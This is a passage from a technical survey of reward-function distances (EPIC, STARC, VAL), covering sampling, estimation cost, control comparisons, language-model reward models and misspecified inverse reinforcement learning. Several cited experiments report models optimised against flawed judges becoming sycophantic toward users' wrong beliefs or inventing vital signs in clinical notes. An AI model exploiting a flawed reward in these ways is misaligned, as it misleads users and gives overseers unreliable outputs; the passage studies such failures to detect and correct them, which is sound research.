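The independent distribution is arguably a reasonable choice, because it almost exactly matches the one that EPIC's proofs require. It keeps the order of the learned rewards and barely changes the distances of the two adversarial ones. But the regression reward's distance rises from 0.036 to 0.128, probably because many of the transitions are now impossible jumps, on which the network is unreliable.

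None of the four distributions exposes Mirage. The independent distribution gives the largest distance, 0.042 (interval 0.009 to 0.086). The noise distribution is the broadest, but it spreads its samples so widely that very few are likely to land near the mirage. A broad distribution is therefore useful only if it covers places that an agent could reach and might have a reason to visit.

### Sampling where optimisation leads

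Training revealed Mirage's flaw in both mazes, but comparing rewards on six of the seven distributions did not. Optimisation drives an agent towards the highest rewards it can find, including mistaken ones, so the trained agent's transitions are a good place to look for errors. The regret bound also supports using these transitions, because its constant K is smallest when the coverage distribution resembles the transitions that the two optimal policies produce.

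Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied a similar choice for language models. A developer has a cheap AI judge and can afford true labels for only a few outputs. The developer uses these labels to correct the judge, then trains the model against the corrected version. The question is which outputs to label. They prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error

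Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and the variance is taken over the distribution from which the developer drew the labelled outputs. Regret includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability in the labelled distribution. This maximum covers training on the corrected judge, on the true reward, and on every weighted average of the two. As in EPIC's bound, a small measured error guarantees little if the optimised model often produces outputs that are rare in the labelled distribution.

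In one experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, but optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labelled answers from the original model still left an error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and gave no evidence of the judge's mistake.

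Dandapanthula and colleagues then drew the answers from an "envelope" distribution, which starts from the model optimised against the judge and gives extra weight to its less likely outputs. With 256 labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model. The ratio of about 31 is close to their theory's prediction of one divided by the original error rate.

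A second experiment used clinical notes, where the judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. The developer could have only eight notes labelled. After training against a judge corrected with notes from the original model, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When the correction used notes from the envelope instead, 1.0% did, slightly below the untrained model's 1.6%. Another language model, rather than doctors, supplied the reference scores.

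Samples from the optimised model alone aren't always enough. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the envelope's extra weighting was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts. This is presumably because the optimised model concentrates on the most overrated kind and rarely produces the others.

Transitions from a policy that is good at the task have the opposite weakness. They may not include the places where a faulty reward would lead an agent, just as the expert's transitions in PointMaze did not include the mirage.

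### A procedure for choosing coverage

These results suggest the following steps for someone who has to compare reward functions:

1. Collect transitions from a mixture of policies that switches within episodes. Include a random policy and, if possible, a competent one. Use the same transitions for every reward in the comparison, and leave out those that could not occur in any environment of interest.
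2. Where possible, train a policy on each reward and add its transitions to the sample. In the two-state example, a sample with only 1% of its transitions out of B puts R1 and R3 0.10 apart. Replacing a tenth of the sample with transitions from an agent trained on R3 raises the distance to 0.24. This requires a training run for each reward, but the agent only has to show where the reward leads, so training doesn't have to reach the optimum.
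3. Recompute the distances with several distributions. McKinney and colleagues, for example, used both a uniform distribution over feasible transitions and the transitions of an expert with some randomness added to widen its coverage. It also helps to vary D while keeping D_S and D_A fixed, and then the reverse, to find out which of the two steps causes a change. For DARD this check is even more important, because, as Wulfe and colleagues note, all the transitions it samples lie close to the coverage distribution. For a STARC distance based on VAL, the user should also vary the fixed policy.
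4. Compare the rankings and the confidence intervals as well as the distances. If a reward's distance changes greatly from one distribution to another, as Mirage's did, find the transitions responsible before using the reward. Agreement between narrow distributions is weak evidence that a reward is safe, since the expert, noise, Jail and wrong-corner distributions all put Mirage less than 0.0001 from the true reward.

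## Estimating distances in large environments

An exact EPIC or STARC distance uses the reward of every transition, which is practical only in small environments. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of an environment with 10,000 states and 100 actions, which has 10 billion transitions. A robot whose joints move continuously has infinitely many. In such environments, one has to estimate the distance from a sample. The main difficulty in estimating EPIC is the number of reward values required. For STARC, it is fitting an accurate value function.

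### EPIC's sampling algorithm

Gleave and colleagues estimate EPIC from two batches of samples:

1. Draw N_V transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution D. The final comparison uses these transitions.
2. Draw N_M pairs, each with a state x from D_S and an action u from D_A.
3. For each transition in the first batch, average R(s, u, x) over the second batch to estimate m(s), the average reward for leaving s. Average R(s', u, x) in the same way to estimate m(s').
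4. Compute R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s). The last term of EPIC's formula, γM, is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the correlation and one can leave it out.
5. Do the same for the other reward function with the same two batches, and take the Pearson distance between the two lists of results.

Step 3 combines every transition in the first batch with every pair in the second, so the number of reward queries grows as N_V × N_M. Each combination takes two queries, one from s and one from s'. But if the transitions are consecutive steps of an episode, each s' is the next step's s, so one can reuse the average already computed for that state.

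Even a small second batch removes all shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(x) − Φ(s) to each R(s, u, x). The average of Φ(x) over the batch is the same for every transition, so only a constant remains after step 4. In the two-state example, the distance between R1 and R2 is still exactly 0 when the second batch contains a single pair.

Other distances are inaccurate when the second batch is small. With a single pair and all eight transitions counted equally, the distance between R1 and R3 is 0.48 if x is A and 0.88 if x is B, instead of 0.71. A small batch has the same effect as a narrow D_S, because in both cases a few states determine all the averages.

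### The cost of a billion queries

Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among their five PointMass rewards on one desktop computer. Each seed is an independent repetition with new random draws.

| Method | Time | Seeds | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick version | 17 seconds | 3 | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full version | 1.9 hours | 30 | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | – | 0.016 |
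| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 3 | 0.32 |
| Policy training | 4.1 hours | 3 | – |

The figure for policy training is an estimate based on 16 minutes and 23 seconds for one policy. The paper's main text gives 31 hours for NPEC instead of 8.3.

For each seed, the quick version of EPIC used 4,096 samples in each batch, which gave about 17 million combinations. The full version used 32,768 in each, which gave 1.07 billion. But both versions took far fewer steps in the environment than the million used to train a single policy: 8,192 for the quick version and 65,536 for the full one.

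This trade-off made sense in PointMass, where each reward is a short formula that a processor can evaluate millions of times a second, but it would not for a large neural reward model. Suppose the model can score 1,000 transitions a second. The full version of EPIC makes a billion queries, which would take 12 days for one reward and one seed. The quick version would take nearly five hours. Training a policy for a million steps queries the reward once per step, so those queries would take 17 minutes. The full version would need about a thousand times as many queries as the training run it was meant to replace.

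The simplest way to save time is to shrink the second batch. For example, with 1,024 transitions and 128 canonicalisation samples, the queries for one reward would take about two minutes at the same speed. Shrinking the first batch is riskier because the comparison can miss rare transitions. If a faulty reward applies to one transition in a thousand, 36% of batches of 1,024 will contain no such transition, compared with 2% of batches of 4,096.

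Canonicalising each reward once and storing the results also helps. With shared batches, five rewards need only five canonicalisations for all 25 comparisons. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest training a network to predict canonical rewards when they are needed for the whole reward function. This would reduce later queries, but unlike the sample averages, the network could leave some shaping in the rewards because of its prediction errors.

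DARD and SRRD can require more computation than EPIC because some of their averages run over pairs of successor states that differ from one transition to the next. According to Nyanhongo and colleagues, the computation for both grows as N_V × N_M². With 100 samples in each batch, that is about a million reward values, compared with about 10,000 for EPIC. The million is an upper limit, since the successors of any one state are usually a small part of the batch. When the rewards come from a recorded list, each value only has to be looked up.

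A recorded list creates a different problem in continuous environments, where the same state almost never occurs twice. The SRRD experiments included StarCraft II, which updates about 16 times a second and has a practically unlimited number of states. Nyanhongo and colleagues grouped similar states and actions into clusters before computing the distances.

Clustering makes the calculation possible but limits what the distance can detect. Shaping cancels fully only if the potential is the same throughout each cluster. If one cluster contains both a near miss and a collision, the distance may not reflect a difference in the values two rewards assign to them. EPIC does not need clusters when the reward function accepts any input, as in the simulated robot tasks of Gleave and colleagues.

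### Fitting a value function for STARC

A STARC distance based on Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) avoids EPIC's large number of combinations but requires a value function for each reward. Skalse and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Choose a policy π, such as one that acts at random, and keep it fixed for all the rewards.
2. For each reward, train a neural network V to predict the expected return from each state under π. Each update uses one step that π took, and moves V(s) towards R(s, a, s') + γV(s').
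3. Draw states and actions, sample next states from the environment, and average R(s, a, s') − V(s) + γV(s') over the next states of each state and action.
4. Estimate the norms and the final distance from these averages. One can also subtract each reward's mean and use the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

If the environment is random, step 3 needs many next states for each state and action. On the slippery floor, for example, changing R1 to give 1 for staying in A and 0 for slipping is an S'-redistribution, so the distance between R1 and the changed reward should be 0. With an exact V, the random policy and equal weight on each state and action, the estimate is about 0.61 with one next state per action, 0.24 with ten and 0.08 with a hundred. Drawing more states and actions doesn't remove this error. A simulator that can return to a chosen state can generate the extra next states, but a real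 robot or a fixed recording usually provides only one.

Errors in V have a similar effect. If the network overestimates the value of each state s by e(s), the formula in step 3 changes by γe(s') − e(s). This is shaping with e as the potential, so the procedure adds new shaping while removing the old. An error that is the same in every state has little effect, but one that varies between states can distort the distance. Under R2, for example, the random policy's values are 5 in A and −5 in B. If the network gives −4 for B, the distance between R1 and R2 rises from 0 to 0.24.

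A high discount factor makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.99, the value of a state can be 100 times as large as a single reward, so a 1% error in V can be as large as the reward.

### Does this bring back the cost of training?

Nyanhongo and colleagues find it somewhat contradictory to rely on value functions, since direct comparison was supposed to avoid the heavy computation of learning a policy. They argue that estimating a value function, which is also an iterative process, can be about as complex as learning a policy. Skalse and colleagues had earlier stressed that the policy stays fixed while the network learns its values. The procedure therefore evaluates a policy without having to improve it.

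The objection is fair about the amount of computation. In a small environment, one round of updates for a fixed policy takes about as much computation as one round of value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy. In a large environment, evaluating a fixed policy and finding the best one both involve training a neural network, which has to be repeated for every reward. Skalse and colleagues say that STARC distances take little computation, but they give no running times for VAL.

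Keeping the policy fixed still has advantages. Policy training can fail because the agent never finds a distant goal, and the developer may then blame the reward. Evaluating a fixed policy involves no such search. Its value function is the only solution to a set of linear equations, one per state. The developer can check the network's estimates by running the policy from a few states and adding up the rewards.

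Using a fixed policy also requires less data. Its steps don't depend on the reward, so the same recorded steps can be used for every reward in the comparison, whereas policy training has to collect new steps for each. Any policy will do, so a developer can choose one already known to be safe. Because values are linear in the reward, rewards that are weighted sums of the same few components need only one value function per component.

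VAL therefore probably needs much less interaction with the environment than policy training, although it may not need much less computation. The one published test in a continuous environment gives reason for concern about whether the fitted values are accurate enough.

### The Reacher test

Skalse and colleagues tested VAL in Reacher, the robot-arm task on which Wulfe and colleagues had tested DARD. Eleven numbers describe the state and two describe the action, and the outcome of each action is certain. The true reward penalises distance from the target and large actions. They compared it with four other rewards:

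- a shaped copy, whose potential is a random weighted sum of the eleven state numbers
- a reward with a second, less important target
- a random weighted sum of the state, action and next-state numbers
- the negated true reward

They used the random policy and fitted V with a four-layer network. Their distances run from 0 to 2, twice the scale used for the other STARC distances above. Both rewards have length 1 after normalisation, so a distance d corresponds to a correlation (strictly, the cosine of the angle between them) of 1 − d²/2.

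| Compared with the true reward | Correct distance | Estimate | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Second target | small | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Negated | 2 | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The estimated distances are in the order Skalse and colleagues expected, but far too large. They say this is probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as positive. They don't consider this a fundamental problem if the aim is only to rank rewards.

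That explanation fits the shaped copy but not the negated reward, whose estimate is too small. Noise also increases each reward's norm, so dividing by the norm leaves less of the true signal. If the errors in the two rewards are independent, the correlation moves towards 0, whether it is positive or negative, and every distance moves towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. This explains both the overestimate for the shaped copy and the underestimate for the negated reward. If both rewards in each pair are equally noisy, the noise variance is about 0.7 times the signal variance for the shaped copy and 1.2 times for the negated reward.

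The noise probably comes from the fitted value functions. With exact values, the true reward and its shaped copy would have the same canonical reward on every transition, so the distance would be 0 for any sample. Reacher is deterministic, so the choice of next states adds no noise. The fitted values may be inaccurate because the network learned from states that the random policy visits, while the comparison drew states uniformly, including some that the network may rarely have seen.

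The results also support ranking rewards less strongly than they seem to. The reward with the second target differs from the true one only by a small extra penalty, yet its estimated distance is much closer to the random reward's than to the shaped copy's. Skalse and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these estimates, so it is unclear whether the gap of 0.12 between the second-target and random rewards would hold if the experiment were repeated. If one reward's values are harder to fit than another's, its estimated distance will also be noisier, which can change the order.

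### Control comparisons

The Reacher test is most useful as a model for checking an estimate. Before relying on a distance between two rewards, a user can run the same procedure on pairs whose correct distance is known. The following table uses the scale from 0 to 1, so the Reacher estimates are half those above:

| Control | Correct distance | Reacher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The reward and itself, with V fitted twice | 0 | – |
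| The reward and a shaped copy | 0 | 0.45 |
| The reward and its negation | 1 | 0.85 |
| The reward and a random reward | about 0.71 | 0.69 |

For VAL, the user should fit V separately for each reward in a control pair, because sharing one fit hides the errors. For example, the exact value function of −R is the negative of the one for R, so the user might reuse the fitted V with its sign reversed. The distance between R and −R would then be exactly 1, however inaccurate V is. The potential for the shaped copy should be about as large as the shaping that the learned reward might contain, since a weak potential makes the test too easy. Two random functions can be correlated by chance, especially if they depend on only a few numbers, so it is better to try several random rewards.

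For EPIC, the first three controls give the expected distances with batches of almost any size, because shaping cancels exactly and reversing the reward's sign reverses the sign of every canonical value. In the maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the true reward's distance from itself was between 0.00004 and 0.00006, which is probably rounding error. A clear failure in one of these controls therefore points to a mistake in the code, such as a wrong discount factor or different batches for the two rewards, but passing them doesn't show that the batches are large enough.

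To find out whether they are, we can repeat the whole estimate with new batches and see how much it varies. Gleave and colleagues did this 30 times for EPIC. They then used bootstrapping, drawing 10,000 new samples with replacement from the existing results to see how much their average varies. This gave them a 95% confidence interval without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. For VAL, each repetition should include a new fit of V, or the interval will leave out what may be the largest source of error.

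A narrow interval doesn't rule out a bias that affects every repetition. Noise in V increases the measured distance between equivalent rewards each time, so a user could get a narrow interval around 0.45 when the correct answer is 0. Measuring the distance between the true reward and its shaped copy would reveal this bias. If that distance is 0.45, a learned reward that is also measured at 0.45 from the true reward may also be equivalent to it.

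Dividing each measured correlation by the shaped copy's to correct for the noise can leave errors, because the noise can differ between rewards. In Reacher, this would raise the second target's correlation from 0.21 to 0.35, but it would change the negated reward's from −0.46 to only −0.76, when the correct value is −1. It is safer to improve the fit of V, with more data or longer training, until the controls are close to their correct values.

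## Comparing reward models for language models

Fitting a value function is the hardest part of estimating a STARC distance in a robot task, but for the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, the value function is usually just an average.

Such a reward model takes a prompt x and a whole response y and returns one score, r(x, y). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting decision problem, in which the prompt is the starting state, the whole response is the action, and the response doesn't determine the next prompt. An episode is therefore a single step from the prompt to an end state, usually without discounting.

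### Subtracting each prompt's average score

Since the potential must be zero where an episode ends, shaping here subtracts Φ(x) from the score of every response to the prompt x. Φ can be any function, so shaping can raise or lower all the scores for a prompt by the same arbitrary amount. Without discounting, the result is the same if we treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, because the potentials of the unfinished responses cancel.

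S'-redistribution plays no role, because every response leads to the same end state. Two nontrivial reward models therefore rank all policies alike exactly when

r'(x, y) = c × r(x, y) + f(x)

for some function f of the prompt and one positive number c that applies to every prompt.

Because the end state has a value of zero, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) becomes

c(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)]

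where Y is a response to x from the fixed policy. The natural choice for that policy is the reference model, meaning the language model from which training starts. To estimate the distance, one samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with both reward models, subtracts each model's average for each prompt, and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of centred scores. With 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each, this requires only 8,000 scores from each reward model. Prompt offsets cancel exactly even if the average comes from only two responses. Both reward models should score the same responses, however, or sampling noise will make equivalent models look different.

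EPIC has no natural version for text. It averages rewards over unrelated next states, which for text would include transitions where the agent adds a word to one conversation and ends up in the middle of another. A reward model cannot take such a transition as input. Without the next state, EPIC's canonicalisation only subtracts the average score of responses drawn without regard to the prompt. Most of those responses would be off topic, such as a recipe in reply to a question about tax, and a reward model's scores for them may mean little.

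Canonicalisation reduces to centring only if the response ends the episode. If a reward model scores each step of an answer, one can add up the scores first. In a long conversation or a task with tools, the next state depends on what the user or the tool returns, so S'-redistribution matters again and the value function is no longer a simple average.

### Two prompts, three responses each

Suppose three reward models, M1, M2 and M3, score three responses to each of two prompts, and the reference model is equally likely to give any of the three responses to a prompt.

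| Prompt and response | M1 | M2 | M3 | M1 centred | M2 centred | M3 centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first | 0 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1, second | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, third | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2, first | 4 | 0 | 13 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2, second | 5 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, third | 6 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The raw scores of M1 and M2 have a correlation of only 0.05, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.69, almost as large as the distance between unrelated rewards. But their centred scores are identical, so the correct distance is 0. M3's raw scores look more similar to M1's than M2's do, with a correlation of 0.57, because M1 and M3 both give higher scores to the second prompt. But M3 reverses M1's order within each prompt, and the centred distance between them is 1.

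Centring doesn't put the prompts on a common scale. If a fourth model matched M1 on the first prompt but made the gaps between rewards on the second ten times as large, it would still give the highest reward to the same response as M1 on each prompt, but its centred distance from M1 would be 0.44. This is correct by STARC's standard, because the fourth model gives the second prompt much more weight and so ranks some policies differently. A user who wants to ignore such differences can calculate a correlation for each prompt and average the results.

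### Preference data leave the offsets undetermined

Developers usually train language reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant, such as 100, to every score for a prompt doesn't change these differences, so preference data can't determine the constant.

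*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy when training penalizes moving away from the reference model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) extends this definition to potential shaping over individual tokens, where the potential is zero at the end of the response.

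A distance that counted prompt offsets would therefore penalise a reward model for something it could not learn from its training data. But the 2023 definition distinguishes rewards that differ in scale, whereas STARC treats them as equivalent. Preference data contain information about scale, because under the Bradley-Terry model people choose the better response 73% of the time if the score gap is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2.

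### When offsets and scale matter

Which differences one can safely ignore depends on how the developer uses the scores:

| Use of the scores | Adding an amount to each prompt | Multiplying all scores by one positive factor | Multiplying each prompt's scores by its own positive factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to a prompt | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Ranking policies by average score (STARC's standard) | harmless | harmless | matters |
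| Training with a fixed penalty for leaving the reference model | harmless | matters | matters |
| Selecting the best responses from a pool of many prompts | matters | harmless | matters |

Scale matters in the third row because training usually maximises the score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

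reference probability × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, whose scores differ by 1. The optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response with probability 0.73. Doubling all the scores raises this to 0.88, even though the STARC distance between the original and doubled scores is 0. Doubling β as well brings it back to 0.73. A difference in scale is therefore harmless if the developer adjusts β for each reward model, but not if the developer replaces the reward model and keeps the old β.

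Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 paper contains a canonical form that keeps the scale. It subtracts from each score β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. For M1's first prompt with β = 1, it subtracts 3.04 instead of the average score, 2. The result equals β times the log of the ratio of the optimal policy's probability for the response to the reference model's. Two rewards therefore have the same form exactly when they lead to the same optimal policy at that β. STARC requires a canonicalisation to be linear, and this one isn't, because doubling the scores doesn't double the amount subtracted. It is also harder to estimate, since a few rare responses with very high scores can dominate the average. A simpler option is to report the centred distance together with the ratio of the two models' spreads.

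### Reward variance and the speed of training

The spread of the centred scores also affects how fast a language model learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, the variance of the scores for one prompt over the current language model's responses. If VAL uses the model that training starts from, the average reward variance is the square of the L2 norm of the centred scores. A STARC distance based on that norm divides by it, so it discards the reward variance.

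"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the initial variance of the reward across responses, averaged over prompts, to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower limit ten times as long. Training slows because the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update the language model, almost vanishes if all likely responses have nearly the same score. The result applies to any reward model, even one that ranks every pair of responses correctly.

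To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They also trained five reward models on preferences that agreed with ArmoRM. The share of prompts whose response pairs came from the initial language model varied from 0% to 100% across the five, and the remaining pairs came from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between them. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

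| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the initial model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

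Training on the sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. A distance of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee the fastest progress. With longer training, imperfect rewards can lose this advantage, because the true reward stops rising sooner when training on them and may fall.

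After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. The correlation with the true gain was −0.28 for accuracy on the initial model's responses and 0.94 for the average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the figures don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. Which reward model worked best also depended on the language model being trained.

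### Offsets can contain useful information

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, which means comparing responses to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how centring affects this filtering. The researchers took 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the responses, and the researchers kept the top 30%. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score over 12 separate responses from two small language models. This subtraction is the same operation as VAL.

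Selecting responses by raw score gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Centring lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although it didn't change the order of responses to any prompt. For the worst-affected model, the drop was about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

With centring, the three models trained on preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. The preference-trained models had evidently learned something about which prompts had good responses, even though the Bradley-Terry objective didn't require this, since it leaves the offsets free.

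However, the offsets do not reliably measure quality. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores but almost none of the variance in human ratings.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term ordered responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower. A centred distance is therefore unsuitable for choosing a reward model to filter data.

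### Published comparisons

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an EPIC or STARC distance between two reward models that score text. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends these distances for evaluating reward models but gives no example from language.

The closest uses are in control tasks. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning vision-language models, which score images against a description of the task, reduced their EPIC distance from the true reward in every environment tested. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the EPIC distance from a reference reward hardly predicted how well the trained agents did. The rank correlation between the distance and the benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of robot tasks and +0.08 on another.

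In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge and compared its scores with reference labels on 5,000 prompts, each with four responses. The correlation was 0.47 over all the responses, but only 0.27 after centring, which means subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the labels. Centring raised the Pearson distance from 0.51 to 0.61.

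Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. When the judge picked the best of four responses, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. This was partly because the judge used only about 20 different scores, which left two thirds of the pairs tied.

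Landesberg repeated the comparison with five judges on about 500 prompts. The distances in the table are calculated from the centred correlations:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Centred correlation | Centred Pearson distance | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 43.6% |
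| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation is higher than the centred one for every judge, so it exaggerates how well a judge can choose between responses to the same prompt. But it ranks the five judges in the correct order of improvement, while the centred correlation wrongly puts GPT-4.1-mini ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. With five judges, this is weak evidence about which correlation is better for ranking judges.

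The choice of responses still matters after centring, just as the choice of transitions matters for EPIC. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main experiment, the share of untied pairs that the judge ordered correctly rose from 68% to 88%. The share rose because the added responses created easier comparisons, although the judge was no better at telling good responses apart.

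Other studies have compared reward models by rank. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had several models rank 7,530 items as answers to the same prompt, then measured how well the rankings agreed with each other and with human rankings. Prompt offsets can't affect this comparison, but ranks omit the size of the differences between rewards, which matters in training.

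*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compared a reward model based on written criteria with several neural reward models. On responses from two language models, Gemma and Qwen, the criteria-based model agreed with the neural models about as well as they agreed with each other. On responses from a third, GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45. According to the paper, closer agreement isn't necessarily better, because models trained on preferences can reward faults such as flattery. A small centred distance between two learned reward models isn't necessarily good either, since both may have learned the same mistake.

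## Using the distances to study reward learning

The claim that a method learns approximately the right reward is precise only if it specifies a distance between rewards. Researchers have used STARC distances mainly to make such claims precise, and then to prove when they hold.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, a rule that says which policy a person with a given reward would follow. Three are common:

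- **Optimality:** the person always takes a best action.
- **Boltzmann rationality:** the person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the best return available after that action and β sets how reliably the person chooses well.
- **Maximal causal entropy:** the person maximises return plus a bonus for randomness.

Real people follow none of these models exactly, so Skalse and Abate asked how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. Suppose the learner assumes the model f, but a person with true reward R behaves according to g. With unlimited data, the learner infers some reward R' for which f(R') equals the observed policy g(R). The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if every such R' is within ε of R. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can explain every policy g produces, and that the inferred reward would be within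 ε of R if f were correct.

The last requirement rules out EPIC as the distance. Behaviour in one environment doesn't reveal S'-redistribution, but S'-redistribution can make the EPIC distance between two rewards almost 1, so no standard model could be ε-robust to anything for any ε below 1. Even with a STARC distance, the optimality model isn't robust when ε is small. In the two-state example, R1 and R5 have the same optimal policy but are 0.37 apart with the minimal canonicalisation, so the model isn't ε-robust to any wrong assumption for any ε below 0.37.

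The other two models do better. Skalse and Abate prove that each is ε-robust to g exactly when a person following g acts as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the person's own. Apart from shaping, S'-redistribution and scaling, that reward can differ from the person's own by about 2ε times the length of the canonical reward, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The earlier conference paper gives half as much. A wrong β does no harm. If the person's β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers twice the true reward, which is at distance 0 from the true reward.

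### Small errors in the assumptions

Skalse and Abate prove that if a behavioural model is continuous, predicting nearly the right policy does not guarantee a reward within distance ε of the right one, for any ε below 1. The guarantee fails because some rewards barely influence behaviour. For example, if a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 has the reward 0.01 × R1, they choose the better action according to R1 50.25% of the time. If their reward is −0.01 × R1, they choose it 49.75% of the time. These two rewards are at distance 1, but it would take more than 100,000 observed choices to tell them apart with 95% confidence.

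Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them large without changing the behaviour. Setting lower and upper limits on the size of the canonical reward would help, but it amounts to assuming that the person is neither almost indifferent nor almost perfect. The upper limit is needed because we can't tell R1 from R5 by observing almost perfect behaviour.

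The results for the discount factor and the dynamics are more negative. If the learner assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, no model that is unaffected by shaping is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on the next state. The same limit holds if the learner assumes slightly wrong dynamics and the model is unaffected by S'-redistribution. Both limits apply to all three common models, since neither shaping nor S'-redistribution affects them. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, although orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart on their scale.

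The limit of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Two rewards that produce identical behaviour at one discount factor can be at distance 1 at another. The learner can't distinguish them from that behaviour, and any reward it returns is at least 0.5 from one of them.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a person who can go straight to a goal or take a detour in two legs. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, each leg of the detour gives 0, and the person discounts at 0.89 while the learner assumes 0.9. Adding 180 to the first leg's reward and subtracting 200 from the second's doesn't change the detour's value at the learner's discount factor, because 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0. The learner may therefore return the altered reward. At the person's own discount factor, the detour is then worth 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, so an agent would take it over the direct route. This is the only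 choice the agent has, and the learned reward leads it to choose wrongly, so the distance is 1.

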